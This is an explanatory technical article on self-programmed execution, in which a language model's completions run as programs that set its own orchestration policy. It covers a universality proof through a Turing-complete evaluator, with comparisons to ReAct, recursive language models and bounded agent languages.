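# Universality of self-written agent programs: what a Turing-complete evaluator implies about model-written orchestration, and what it does not

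## What is a self-written agent program?

A language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and returns another text, the completion. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many such calls, usually with tools such as web search or file access. Between calls, ordinary software determines what the model reads next and whether to call it again. In most agents, people write that software in advance, but in a self-written agent program the model writes it. The completion is itself a computer program, and running it determines what the next prompt contains, when the model receives it and when the work ends. O'Connor (2026) named this arrangement self-programmed execution (SPE) and analyzed it mathematically in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*.

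### Why something besides the model must carry the state

Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes a bare language model as having no memory between calls and no loop: it answers one prompt and stops. Anthropic tells programmers who use its Claude models to send the full conversation history with each request, because its interface is stateless by default. When a chatbot appears to remember an earlier remark, other software has kept the transcript and sent all of it again.

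For example, a user might want a summary of README.md, the text file that usually explains a software project. The model cannot open the file, so its most useful first completion is a request to open it. Some software must recognise the request, fetch the text and put it into a second prompt with the user's original instruction, which the model no longer has. The model then returns a summary, which the software must recognise as the final answer rather than another request.

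Engineers call this software the harness. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, use the word broadly, for the whole layer of tools, memory, permission limits, execution loops and feedback that turns a stateless model into a working agent. Usage is still unsettled, but for present purposes the important distinction is one that O'Connor draws between two jobs inside the harness. One is execution: opening the file, sending the prompt, running code. The other is orchestration, which means keeping a record of earlier turns and choosing what the model sees on the next one. (The word often suggests a team of agents. Here a single agent that takes several turns needs orchestration too.)

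An orchestration policy is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and a completion. The state is whatever the software holds between two calls, such as the transcript so far. Many policies would work for the README task. The software could paste in the whole file or only its first page. It could have the model summarise each section and then summarise the summaries, or it could show the result to a second model before stopping. The code for opening files is the same in every case.

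### One task, three designs

The standard agent is a fixed loop around a menu of actions. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. For questions about Wikipedia, the menu had three actions: "search" returned the first five sentences of a page, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" ended the task with an answer. After each search or lookup, the software added the result to the context, which held all earlier observations and actions, and called the model again.

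Suppose the menu for the README task is instead "read" and "finish". On the first turn the model writes that it needs the file and picks "read". The harness opens the file, appends the text to the record and calls the model again, and the model picks "finish" with its summary. The model chose the actions and their arguments, and it could add any reasoning to the record. The harness fixed the rest. It keeps the whole record, starts another turn after every "read" and ends the run on "finish". If the file is so long that it overflows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, no completion on this menu can shorten the record. A completion also can't change a limit that people have built into the loop. In one variant, Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, after which the software fell back on a method that used no tools.

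A recursive language model (RLM) gives the model a programming environment instead of a menu (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025, *Recursive Language Models*). The user's text is stored in a variable, and the model at first sees only its length, a short opening passage and how to access its parts. The model writes code, the harness runs it, and the code can itself call a model. With the text of README.md in the variable, a few lines could split the file at its headings, call a model to summarize each piece in one sentence, and join the results. A menu could also include an action for calling another model, but then, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the main model has to write out each piece of delegated work explicitly, whereas code can delegate any number of pieces in a loop.

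The harness still runs its own loop around this code. On each round it prompts the main model with the history, runs the code the model returns, and appends that code and a short description of its printed output to the history. If a variable called Final then has a value, the run ends and returns that value as the answer. The model therefore has complete control over the delegated calls and over when to fill in Final, but it moves from one of its own turns to the next by a rule that people wrote. This rule is not technically necessary. Zhang and colleagues remark that the main model's own horizon could move into a variable as well, though they typically want to limit the number of rounds.

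Self-programmed execution removes the outer loop. Its basic step is the self-call, which O'Connor defines in one line:

self-call(prefix) = eval(complete(prefix))

Here "complete" sends a text, the prefix, to the model and obtains the completion, and "eval" runs that completion as a program. The part of the system that does the running is the evaluator. To start things off, a person supplies a short seed program that prompts the model once, with the request to summarise README.md, and evaluates whatever comes back. The completion might be this:

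```
text := read_file("README.md")
self_call("Write a program that returns a summary of: " + text)
```

The evaluator opens the file, builds the new prompt and calls the model with it. The second completion might be a single line that returns the sentence "A tool for renaming photographs." It contains no self-call, so the run ends. These few lines contain all the decisions that belonged to the loop in the other designs, along with any mistakes. If the first program had left out the variable "text", the second prompt would have lacked the file's contents, and no outer loop would have added them. The second prompt already lacks the user's original wording, because the program did not pass it on.

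| | ReAct | Recursive language model | Self-programmed execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the main model's next prompt | Harness: the full record | Harness: past code and short notes on its output | Model's program |
| Another turn for the main model | Harness: after every action except "finish" | Harness: until Final has a value | Model's program, by a self-call |
| Calls to further models | None on the Wikipedia menu | Model's code | Model's program |
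| End of the run | Model picks "finish", or the harness reaches a step limit | Model's code sets Final, and the harness checks for it | Model's program ends without another self-call |

Even in the right-hand column, people write the seed program and decide which tools exist, and the harness opens the files and runs the code. O'Connor counts the evaluator's inner workings as orchestration policy only where they restrict which next states the model can bring about. This is O'Connor's answer to the objection that "run whatever comes back" is itself a fixed rule, and so an orchestration policy. By this criterion, an evaluator that rejected every program with more than one self-call would be imposing a policy, but one that runs any program as written would not, because it lets the completion determine the next state.

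In their survey, Fu and colleagues distinguish the infrastructure that a system provides from the code that an agent creates and runs while it works, such as tests, temporary tools and small workflows. They place that code within the agent's loop, whereas in SPE any loop is part of the code the agent creates.

### Programs as data

How much a completion can do once an evaluator runs it depends on whether the evaluator is Turing complete. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes an imaginary machine with a finite number of internal states, a tape of squares that each hold one symbol, and a table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of state and symbol, and gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. On a tape full of 0s, two rules are enough to write 0, 1, 0, 1 without end: in state 1, write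 0, move right and enter state 2; in state 2, write 1, move right and enter state 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the definition assumes an infinite tape and unlimited time so that no function is excluded merely because it takes too much memory or time to compute. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that such machines can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can. A system is Turing complete if it can run any computation a Turing machine can, given the same unlimited time and memory. Nearly all programming languages are Turing complete, but a Turing-complete system may still be too slow or awkward for a particular job.

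Turing also designed a single machine that can do the work of any of the others, given that machine's rules as text on its tape. In Turing's notation, a state is a D followed by as many As as the state's number, and a symbol is a D followed by some number of Cs (none for 0, one for 1). The rule "in state 1, on a 0, write 0, move right, enter state 2" becomes the string DADDRDAA. The universal machine keeps these strings in one region of its tape and a running record of what the imitated machine would be doing in another. At each step it searches for the rule that matches the latest entry in the record, then writes the next entry. Changing the strings changes the behaviour without any change to the machine itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses how plain the mechanism is, since the program and its output sit on the same tape and the machine handles both as sequences of letters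 to copy, mark, erase and compare.

Lisp, one of the oldest programming languages, made the same idea convenient. A Lisp program is a list, and lists are also the data that Lisp programs work on, so the language needs a way to mark which is meant. Lisp evaluates `(+ 1 2)` to 3, but `(quote (+ 1 2))` returns the list itself. Another program can then inspect that list or alter it, for instance by replacing the plus sign with a multiplication sign. The function `eval` runs a list as a program, so `(eval (quote (+ 1 2)))` gives 3, and the altered list would give 2. McCarthy, in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, defined `eval` in about a page of Lisp's own notation, along with a companion function, `apply`, that relies on it. As McCarthy noted, `apply` is Lisp's theoretical counterpart to Turing's universal machine, and in practice it serves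 as an interpreter, the software that runs programs.

A completion reaches the harness as a string of characters which, like a quoted list, does nothing until software acts on it. ReAct's harness searches the string for the name of an available action. An evaluator instead runs the string as a program, which then controls the computation, much as the rules on the tape control a universal Turing machine.

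### The claim, and what it leaves open

If the evaluator is Turing complete and the programs it runs can call the model, then a single completion can install any computable orchestration policy for the turns that follow, meaning any policy that some program could carry out. A completion for the README task could therefore set up a copy of ReAct's loop, including its growing record, or a copy of the RLM's loop. It could ask for five summaries and keep the shortest. It could also install a policy that treats later completions as text for a loop to process instead of as programs. O'Connor proves a precise version of this claim.

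The claim is about what a completion can express, and it does not settle who chooses the policy. A person could have written the two-line README program a week earlier and built it into the harness. The model would then have received the same second prompt, with no sign of who wrote the program. O'Connor fully grants that someone outside the model could specify any orchestration program the model can write. On this account, SPE is distinguished by who is responsible for the policy.

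A third question is which programs a model actually writes, and this has to be answered by observation. Although every computable policy is open to it, a model might write the simplest possible loop each time because that was the most common kind of agent code in its training data. Another model might produce a new arrangement for every task. The theorem is about the evaluator and the possible completions, and doesn't assign probabilities to those completions, so it holds for both models.

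## Why can such a program install any computable orchestration policy?

O'Connor's proof combines two facts about an evaluator. First, a one-line seed program lets the model's next completion put the evaluator into any state in which it waits for the model. Second, those states include exact working copies of every harness that a computer could run. One completion can therefore install any such harness. To prove either fact, we first need to define mathematically what a harness is and what counts as a copy.

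### Harnesses as agentic machines

O'Connor describes a harness as an agentic machine, X = (S, p, h), where S is the set of its possible states. The prompt function p maps a state s to the prompt p(s) that the model receives in that state. The harness function h maps a state s and a completion c to whatever comes next, h(s, c), so h is the orchestration policy written as a function. Each machine also has a set P of possible prompts and a set C of possible completions, and O'Connor compares only machines that share both sets.

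Usually h(s, c) is another state in S, and the model gets another turn. It can also be "halt", which means that the run is over, or ↑ (divergence), which means that the software computes forever without calling the model again. For example, McCarthy defines the factorial of 0 as 1, and the factorial of any other n as n times the factorial of n − 1. Starting from 3, the computation counts down to 0 and stops, but starting from −1 it continues to −2, −3 and so on forever. If a completion made a harness run this program on −1, the outcome would be ↑. A run in which the model takes infinitely many turns does not count as divergence, because each turn leads to a state in S.

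The ReAct harness for the README task, with its menu of "read" and "finish", fits this description if we treat the file's contents as fixed. A state is the record so far, and p(s) is the whole record. If c calls "read", then h(s, c) is the record with c and the file's text appended. If c calls "finish", then h(s, c) = halt. After any other completion, the harness could append that completion and an error message to the record.

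### Copies that the model cannot detect

Let X′ = (S′, p′, h′) be another machine with the same prompts and completions. An embedding of X′ into X is a map e that takes each state of X′ to a state of X and never takes two states to the same one. It must also satisfy two conditions for every state s in S′ and every completion c:

p(e(s)) = p′(s)

h(e(s), c) = e(h′(s, c))

The condition on prompts means the model receives the same text in the copied state e(s) as in the original state s. The condition on transitions means copying a state and then applying a completion gives the same result as applying the completion and then copying. O'Connor also sets e(halt) = halt and e(↑) = ↑, so the copy halts or diverges exactly when the original does.

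For example, suppose X is the ReAct harness with an extra switch. While the switch is on, the prompt contains only the last page of the record. If nothing turns the switch on, the map from each ordinary record to the same record with the switch off is an embedding of the ordinary ReAct harness into X. If the tenth "read" turned the switch on automatically, the condition on transitions would fail at that step, because the resulting record would have the switch on and so would not be the copy of any ordinary record.

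O'Connor proves that the model cannot distinguish a state from its copy. Suppose X′ starts in state s, X starts in state e(s), and both machines receive the same completions c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. Let sₖ and tₖ be the states of X′ and X, respectively, after k completions, so that s₀ = s and t₀ = e(s). A machine that has halted or diverged stays that way. The proof shows by induction that tₖ = e(sₖ) for every k.

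For k = 0, this is just the choice of starting states. Now assume that tₖ = e(sₖ) for some k. If X′ has already halted or diverged, then so has X, and neither changes again. Otherwise,

tₖ₊₁ = h(tₖ, cₖ₊₁) = h(e(sₖ), cₖ₊₁) = e(h′(sₖ, cₖ₊₁)) = e(sₖ₊₁).

Here we can replace tₖ with e(sₖ) by the assumption, and move e to the outside by the condition on transitions. So the claim holds for k + 1, and therefore for every k. The condition on prompts then gives p(tₖ) = p(e(sₖ)) = p′(sₖ). After each completion, the two machines send the model the same prompt, or both have halted, or both have diverged.

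A model that samples its completions at random may respond differently on two runs. But since the prompts match, each response has the same probability in the original and the copy. The copy might be slower or use more memory, but this can affect the model's responses only if it shows up in a prompt.

As O'Connor points out, this proof never uses the requirement that e be one-to-one. That requirement makes an embedding stricter than indistinguishability. For example, one machine might have two states that send prompt A and one that sends prompt B, while a second has one A state and two B states, and neither ever changes state, whatever the model writes. The model cannot distinguish any state of one machine from a state of the other that sends the same prompt. Yet neither machine embeds in the other, because the first machine's two A states would need two separate A states in the second, which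 has only one, and the same problem arises with the B states in the other direction.

### Loading a state with one completion

A large system might contain a copy of some harness but have no way to get to it. O'Connor therefore defines the states that a single completion can reach from a state x:

Reach(x) = the set of all t in S such that h(x, c) = t for some c in C

The proof requires only that one suitable completion exist, however unlikely any model is to write it. The framework treats a model as a function M from prompts to probability distributions over completions, and M appears in neither the definition of Reach nor the proof.

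A state x completion-generates a machine X′ if some embedding of X′ puts every copied state in Reach(x), meaning that one completion can take x to the copy of any state of X′. An SPE state is a state of X that completion-generates X itself, so one completion from it can load any state of an embedded copy of the whole machine.

O'Connor gives examples small enough to check by hand. Each state, prompt and completion is either 0 or 1, and the prompt in each state is the state's own number. Since an embedding must preserve prompts, the only embedding of such a machine into itself maps each state to itself. An SPE state must therefore be able to reach both 0 and 1 in one step. In the table, a is the current state, b is the completion, and addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0.

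| Harness function | Reachable from 0 | Reachable from 1 | SPE states |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(a, b) = a + b | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | Both |
| h(a, b) = ab | 0 only | 0 and 1 | 1 only |
| h(a, b) = a | 0 only | 1 only | None |

If h(a, b) = ab, the completion 0 takes the machine from state 1 to state 0, where it stays whatever the model writes. If h(a, b) = a, the harness ignores completions, so no completion can take the machine from one state to the other, even though the machine embeds in itself, as every machine does. Whether a state is an SPE state therefore depends on what completions can do, and the presence of a copy is not enough.

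The ReAct harness for the README task has no SPE states either. Its prompt is the full record, so once again the only embedding of the machine into itself maps every state to itself. Every completion that does not end the run lengthens the record, so no completion can return the run to its starting record.

Running one machine inside another does not change what a completion can load. Let e be a one-to-one embedding of Y into X, and let y be a state of Y. O'Connor proves that y and its copy e(y) completion-generate the same machines. If y can load a machine, so can e(y), because e copies each loaded state into X. Conversely, any state that e(y) reaches has the form h(e(y), c) = e(h(y, c)), so it is the copy of a state that y reaches. We can then carry the whole loaded machine back into Y, but this step requires e to be one-to-one so that each copy has a single original.

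### The seed theorem

The evaluator in the proof runs programs in a small Turing-complete language, ISWIM ("If you See What I Mean"), in which a program evaluates the argument of a function before applying the function. O'Connor adds three things to it. The expression `lm q` calls the model with the prompt q. A quotation, ⌜E⌝, is the program E as data, like a quoted list in Lisp. Finally, `eval` runs a quoted program according to a single rule:

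eval(⌜E⌝) → E

The program `let d = lm "Name a color." in length(d)` sends its prompt and waits for the completion. O'Connor writes a program paused at a model call as K[lm q], where q is the prompt and K[ ] is the rest of the program with a hole in place of the call. Here q is "Name a color." and K[ ] is `let d = [ ] in length(d)`. If the model returns "red", the evaluator puts "red" in the hole and computes its length, which is 3.

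These paused programs are the states of the evaluator when we treat it as an agentic machine. The prompt function maps K[lm q] to q. To find the next state, we put the completion c in the hole and run K[c] until it pauses at another model call. If it finishes without making another call, the outcome is halt, as it is for "red". If it runs forever without making another call, the outcome is ↑. All of these programs are closed, meaning they define every variable they use. O'Connor assumes that the quotation of any closed program is an allowed completion, however long, though any real system limits the length.

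The seed program is the self-call in this notation:

x₀ = let c = lm q in eval c

The seed theorem is that x₀ is an SPE state of the evaluator, whatever the prompt q. To prove it, let β be any state of the evaluator. Since β is a closed program, ⌜β⌝ is an allowed completion. When the model returns it, the seed resumes as follows:

let c = ⌜β⌝ in eval c → eval(⌜β⌝) → β

The program β is already paused at a model call, so the evaluator stops there and h(x₀, ⌜β⌝) = β. Since β could be any state, Reach(x₀) contains every state of the evaluator. The identity embedding therefore meets the definition, which completes the proof.

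This is more than the definition requires, since it would be enough for x₀ to reach every state of some copy of the evaluator. A state of the evaluator is itself a program, so the model can load a state by writing it out. This would not work without `eval`. If we replace the seed with `let c = lm q in length(c)`, the model can still return the same quotation ⌜β⌝, but the program only measures its length and halts, so no completion can lead to another state.

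### A loop that copies any computable harness

What remains is to show that the evaluator's states include a copy of every computable harness. Let X′ = (S′, p′, h′) be the machine to copy. It is computable if ordinary programs can do its work between model calls. In detail, this requires

- a code enc(s) for each state s, in the form of data, with different codes for different states;
- a program Prompt that takes enc(s) to the prompt p′(s);
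- a program Step that takes enc(s) and a completion c to the next move.

If h′(s, c) is a state t, Step returns next(enc(t)), where the label "next" makes the loop continue. If h′(s, c) = halt, Step returns the label halt. If h′(s, c) = ↑, Step runs forever. Neither program may itself call the model, since an extra call would send the model a prompt that the original harness never sends.

The loop that joins them is the same for every machine:

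```
Loop(z) =
    let q = Prompt(z) in
    let c = lm q in
    case Step(z, c) of
        next(z2) => Loop(z2)
        halt     => done
```

Here z is the code of the current state, and "done" can be any fixed value. Loop calls itself. ISWIM has no special command for recursion, so a standard construction is to pass the function to itself as an argument, which gives it a copy to call.

If we run Loop(enc(s)), it computes the prompt p′(s) and pauses at the model call. The paused program is the copy of s:

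```
e(s) =
    let c = lm p′(s) in
    case Step(enc(s), c) of
        next(z2) => Loop(z2)
        halt     => done
```

The map e is an embedding. The paused call is lm p′(s), so p(e(s)) = p′(s), as the condition on prompts requires. The text of e(s) contains enc(s), and different states have different codes, so e is one-to-one.

For the condition on transitions, suppose the model returns c. If h′(s, c) is a state t, then Step returns next(enc(t)), and the program continues with Loop(enc(t)), which computes the prompt for t and pauses at the program e(t). So h(e(s), c) = e(t). If h′(s, c) = halt, then Step returns halt, and the program finishes without calling the model again. If h′(s, c) = ↑, then Step runs forever without calling the model, so the evaluator diverges too. In every case h(e(s), c) = e(h′(s, c)).

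By the seed theorem, the seed x₀ can reach every state of the evaluator, including the copy e(s) of each state s of X′. The completion ⌜e(s)⌝ loads that copy. So the seed completion-generates every computable agentic machine with the same prompts and completions, which is O'Connor's universality result. By the earlier proof about embeddings, the model then receives the same prompts as it would from the original harness.

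This framework includes recursive language models, whose code calls models as it runs, even though Step itself may not call a model. Each of those calls is a turn like any other. We can include the partly executed code in the state, and Step then runs it only as far as its next model call.

Requiring a policy to be computable excludes some policies, such as continuing only if the program in the latest completion would eventually finish. No program can decide this correctly in every case. A human programmer couldn't implement this policy either, so the restriction doesn't leave the model with fewer policies than a person has.

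### A drafter and a checker

For example, suppose the policy is to summarize README.md with one round of review. One model call writes a draft, and another compares it with the file and replies with "OK" or names a fault. If there is a fault, a third call writes a second draft and the run ends. The seed's prompt includes the file's single sentence, so the program needs no tools.

The machine has three kinds of state. In ["draft"], there is no draft yet. In ["check", d], a draft d is ready for the checker. In ["redraft", d, r], the checker has replied to d with the criticism r. Since d and r can be any text, there are infinitely many states, but two short functions cover them all. The completion that installs the policy is this program:

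```
readme := "Renames photographs by the date taken."

Prompt(z):
    if z = ["draft"]:
        return "Summarize this file: " + readme
    if z = ["check", d]:
        return "Reply OK if the summary fits the file,"
             + " or name one fault. File: " + readme
             + " Summary: " + d
    if z = ["redraft", d, r]:
        return "Rewrite the summary to fix the fault. File: "
             + readme + " Summary: " + d + " Fault: " + r

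Step(z, c):
    if z = ["draft"]:
        return next(["check", c])
    if z = ["check", d]:
        if c = "OK": return halt(d)
        else:        return next(["redraft", d, c])
    if z = ["redraft", d, r]:
        return halt(c)

Loop(z):
    c := lm(Prompt(z))
    case Step(z, c) of
        next(z2):     return Loop(z2)
        halt(answer): return answer

Loop(["draft"])
```

The last line starts the loop, which computes its first prompt and pauses at e(["draft"]). In the proof, the completion was the quotation of the paused program, but any program that reaches the same pause without another model call also works. This example adds the final draft to halt, so that the program returns something useful. The addition does not affect the embedding, because an agentic machine records only that the run has ended.

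In the following run, the checker finds a fault. The table gives the coded state inside each paused program.

| State | Completion | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Seed x₀ | The program above | ["draft"] |
| ["draft"] | "A tool for photographs." | ["check", "A tool for photographs."] |
| ["check", "A tool for photographs."] | "It omits renaming." | ["redraft", "A tool for photographs.", "It omits renaming."] |
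| ["redraft", "A tool for photographs.", "It omits renaming."] | "A tool that renames photographs by date." | Halt, with this sentence as the answer |

Suppose a person built the same three kinds of state into an ordinary harness. After receiving the criticism "It omits renaming.", that harness would move to the "redraft" state and send the corresponding prompt. In the evaluator, the criticism fills the hole in the paused program, Step returns the code of the "redraft" state, and Loop computes the same prompt, so the model receives identical text in both systems.

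The policy also has a flaw, which the evaluator reproduces. If the checker writes "OK." with a period, the text does not match "OK", so Step treats the approval as a criticism and requests another draft. The theorem applies to bad policies as well as good ones. The model could not fix the flaw by returning a corrected program as its next completion, because Step would store that program as a draft or a criticism and never pass it to `eval`.

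SPELL, O'Connor's Lisp dialect for running self-programmed agents, includes a similar pattern. A checker diagnoses a problem and instructs a worker. The worker returns its attempt to the checker, which either continues the loop or declares the work complete. *Spell*, the language's public code repository, includes a game of twenty questions as a runnable example of such a loop.

### Which step needs Turing completeness

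The seed theorem relies on `eval` and the ability to quote programs and call the model, but not on Turing completeness. In a much weaker language, the same seed would still reach every paused program, but those programs could carry out fewer policies.

The copying step needs Turing completeness, which guarantees that Prompt and Step exist for every computable machine and that Loop can repeat without a fixed limit. McCarthy described a similar increase in power for Lisp. Combining the basic operations that build lists and take them apart gives only a limited class of functions, but adding conditional expressions and recursive definitions extends that class to all computable functions.

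Many useful policies don't need a Turing-complete language. The drafter and checker require only text comparison, text joining and three model calls, so a language with strictly limited loops could express them. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines such a language for describing agents. Its only form of recursion is a loop with a limit n chosen in advance. Each repetition lowers the limit by one, and at zero the loop returns its current input. Liu proves that every such loop ends after at most n repetitions, provided that each model and tool call ends. With a limit of 20 and a price of one cent per model call, a run can cost at most 20 cents. But if the review policy requires drafting to continue until the checker approves, no choice of n is always enough.

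Suppose we added a rule to Liu's language for running completions, and only completions, as programs. A run could then go on indefinitely, because each completion could contain a new self-call. But no single completion could install an unlimited loop. The model would have to keep supplying the next piece of the loop, and the run would end as soon as it stopped doing so.

*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that depends on the model in this way, although its language has no such limit on recursion. The language adds one construct, `invoke`, to the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs only define and apply functions. `invoke` combines the model call and the evaluation in one rule: it shows the model a compact description of some named inputs, uses the code the model returns as the body of a function, and runs that function on the inputs.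 As in a recursive language model, the code can refer to a long file by name.

The model can create an ordinary agent loop by ending each piece of code with another `invoke` that passes on the same inputs and a history including the latest result. Li and colleagues consider this impractical in Python, where it wastes memory. It also makes it harder to reuse stored work from earlier model calls, because reuse requires each new prompt to begin with the exact text of the previous one. In JAZ, their working system, the harness adds the repeated call, which restores a fixed outer loop.

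## If a person could write the same program, why does it matter who writes it?

By the seed theorem, one completion can put the evaluator into any of its states. A person can do this directly, because whoever starts the system chooses its first state. If a model's answer to the seed would lead to the state β, a person can skip the seed and start the evaluator in β. A person and a model can therefore implement the same computable policies, and the run from β onward does not depend on which of them wrote the program.

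### The same run from two authors

Suppose a model answers the seed with the drafter-and-checker program, and let β be the state in which the program waits for the first draft. A person types in the same program and starts the run at β. Let sₖ and tₖ be the states of the model's run and the person's run after k completions. Then s₀ is the seed, while s₁ and t₀ are both β. Both runs use the same harness function, so if they receive the same completions from β onward, sₖ₊₁ = tₖ for every k. The prompts also match, and because the model has no memory of writing the program, each completion has the same probability in both runs. If both runs have the same files and tools, the only difference is that the model's run makes one extra call.

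The seed need not produce the same program every time. A model might return the drafter and checker in 70% of runs and a single request for a summary in the other 30%. A person could reproduce even this, by choosing between the two programs at random with the same odds. In general, if r is some way for the run to continue after the first completion, and q is the seed's prompt, then

P(r) = Σ P(β | q) · P(r | β)

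where the sum covers every state β to which the first completion can lead. The second factor is the same whoever wrote the program. The model's authorship enters only through the first factor, the probability that the model answers q with a program that leads to β.

SPELL's initial program is a prompt and a self-call by default, but users can replace it with their own. O'Connor suggests, for example, a program that combines an ordinary self-call with fixed steps, such as running tests or calling a review agent. In that case, a person writes the outer part of the orchestration and the model writes the inner part. Even with the default initial program, a person has chosen the opening prompt and decided that the completion will run as a program.

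### When the author chooses, and what the author knows

If the set of policies is the same, the differences must lie in how someone picks one. The most obvious difference is timing. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent workflows by when their structure is fixed: offline, before any particular task; after the task arrives but before the work starts; or during the work. It also records how far the structure can change during a run. The structure may not change at all, or the system may select parts of it, generate a new one, or edit the one in use.

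In this scheme, a standard ReAct harness has a fixed offline structure. A model that installs the drafter and checker in its first completion generates a structure before the work starts. If the model ends each program with a self-call and writes the next program after seeing the latest result, it edits the structure during the work. Self-programmed execution has no single place in the scheme because the model's program determines when later choices happen.

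| Author and moment | What the author has seen | How the policy can change later |
|---|---|---|
| Person, before any task | Examples of expected tasks | Through branches written in advance |
| Person, after the task arrives | The task, and any files the person has read | The person can pause the run and edit the program |
| Model, installing a whole loop at once | The seed's prompt | Only as the loop allows |
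| Model, writing a new program each turn | Whatever the previous program passed on | At every self-call |

Whoever chooses the program later can use more information. For example, a person might build a harness that pastes whole files into the prompt, and two months later a user might ask for a summary of a 400-page README. A model that checks the file's length before writing its next program can switch to summarizing one section at a time. The person could also have planned for this by adding a branch for files longer than 50 pages. A policy is a function of the current state and the completion, so its author can prepare a response to every case they can describe in advance. For the remaining cases, the person could add a final branch that has the model write a program and then runs it, but that branch is a self-call, so the model would be making the choice.

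However, the model doesn't always make the better informed choice. If it answers the seed with a complete loop, it commits to a program after seeing only the seed's prompt, before opening the file. A person who had read the file could have fitted the program to it. It is rarely practical for people to do this for every task, but that doesn't change the set of policies.

O'Connor bases the distinction on "what entity is responsible for expressing" the policy, and explicitly not on the range of policies the system can express, still less on those a given model does express. Responsibility here means authorship, which affects how people fix faults. In the drafter-and-checker program, a reply of "OK." with a period counted as a criticism. If a person had built this fault into a harness, it would affect every run until someone repaired the harness. When a model writes the fault, it belongs to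 one completion, and repairing that program does little for future runs, which may have a different fault or none. Someone has to change what the model tends to write, for instance through its instructions, or replace the seed to take the choice back from the model. Authorship does not settle who is to blame for a bad result, because a person still decided to run whatever the model returned.

### Is "evaluate the completion" a fixed policy?

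The objection that "run whatever comes back" is itself a fixed policy can be made stronger, because it is possible to give self-programmed execution an outer loop. An online technical note, *Any symbolic program with LLM calls is a select/call program*, shows how to rewrite a program that makes model calls in this form:

```
while (P := select(K)) is not None:
    r = call(P)
    K = K + r
```

K holds everything the program needs to resume, including loop counters and unfinished work. `select` does ordinary computation until it reaches the end of the program or the next model call, whose prompt it returns. The rewritten program makes the same calls in the same order. The same rewriting works for O'Connor's evaluator because it also does only ordinary computation between calls. K then contains the program the model wrote, and `select` runs it.

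Part of the objection is right under O'Connor's definitions, because the seed has an orchestration policy, as every other state does. But O'Connor calls a policy fixed, roughly, when there are next states that no completion can reach. The seed's policy isn't fixed in this sense, because every next state can be reached by some completion. An unchanging loop in the source code doesn't by itself make the policy fixed, since a loop of the form above need not put any state out of reach.

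The criterion can be applied to two rules in version 0.1.0 of SPELL. Under the first, when a model's program fails with an error, the runtime adds an error message and a recovery prompt and calls the model again. People wrote this rule, and it affects what the model sees after a mistake. But a program that runs without error never triggers it, so the rule makes no state unreachable and does not count as fixed policy.

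SPELL's rule for messages between agents gives a different result. If a message is waiting for an agent, the runtime replaces the final instruction of the next program that agent writes, so that the agent sees the message before it acts. Whatever the agent writes, its next prompt therefore contains the message. By O'Connor's criterion, the policy is fixed on that turn, though it may not be on the next.

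This criterion answers the objection, but it doesn't account for how hard the programs are to write. An evaluator that accepted only programs spelled backwards would leave every state reachable, so it would impose no fixed policy, but a model might hardly ever write a program that runs. The people who design an evaluator can therefore strongly influence which policies a model writes without restricting which ones it could write.

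### Does an agent that runs code already have this power?

Another objection is that some agents, such as recursive language models (RLMs), can already run code that calls a model. If that code can contain any orchestration program, self-programmed execution (SPE) seems to add nothing. O'Connor puts RLMs in a separate class because of their outer loop, but does not check an RLM against the definition of an SPE state. The conclusion below is an inference from the definitions, and neither O'Connor nor Zhang and colleagues state it.

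The answer depends on which model calls count as turns. If only the main model's calls count, the prompt is a record that grows on every turn, as in the ReAct harness, so no main state is an SPE state, and O'Connor's classification holds.

In O'Connor's framework, however, the calls an RLM delegates from its code also count as turns. The main model can return code that contains the Loop function from the universality proof, with a delegated call in place of `lm`. This code can imitate any computable harness, including the RLM's own, while the real outer loop waits for it to finish. The prompts match the original harness's as long as the same model answers both kinds of call and receives exactly the text the code sends.

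The difficulty comes when the imitated harness halts, because the code finishes and the outer loop takes over again. If the variable Final has no value, the outer harness prompts the main model for another turn at a point where the original would have stopped. This breaks the condition on transitions, so the imitation is not an embedding. The model can prevent this by writing code that sets Final just before it finishes. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the harness checks Final as soon as the code ends, before making any further call, so the whole run halts when the imitated harness does. All the conditions for an embedding then hold, which makes a main state of this idealized RLM an SPE state that can load every computable harness, and the objection is correct for such a system.

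Small changes to the design reverse this result. In the system that Zhang and colleagues tested, the main model marks its final answer with special tags to distinguish it from a plan for the next turn. Suppose a harness accepts these tags only in a completion that contains no code. At least one more main turn then follows any code, so a state waiting for a delegated call cannot halt next. A main state x can halt next, because the model can write the tags, and a copy of x must also be able to halt next. The copy must therefore be a main state with x's history as its prompt, but every reachable main state has a longer history. So x is no longer an SPE state, although the only obstacle is an extra turn that a user would barely notice.

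The choice of models matters too. In their experiments with GPT-5 as the main model, Zhang and colleagues sent the delegated calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini. A delegated call that imitated a main turn would therefore go to GPT-5-mini, which might respond differently from GPT-5 to the same prompt.

The limit on recursion depth also matters. At depth zero, the code can't call a model at all. A depth of one is enough for Loop because it allows plain model calls. Greater depths also let the code start further RLMs, but each of these stores the text it receives in a variable and gives its main model only a description of that text. If the code could call only RLMs, it would not control the exact prompt the main model receives.

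O'Connor's contrast still holds, but only as a difference in defaults. If the model's code doesn't arrange what comes next, the run ends in self-programmed execution but continues in an RLM. To get around the RLM's default, a model has to write an orchestrator inside a system that already has one.

### Equal computing power and ease of expression

Two systems can therefore allow the same policies while one makes a given policy much harder to write. Programming-language researchers studied this problem long before language models existed. In *On the expressive power of programming languages*, Felleisen (1991) argued that the usual way of comparing languages, by the functions they can compute, is useless because most languages can compute every computable function.

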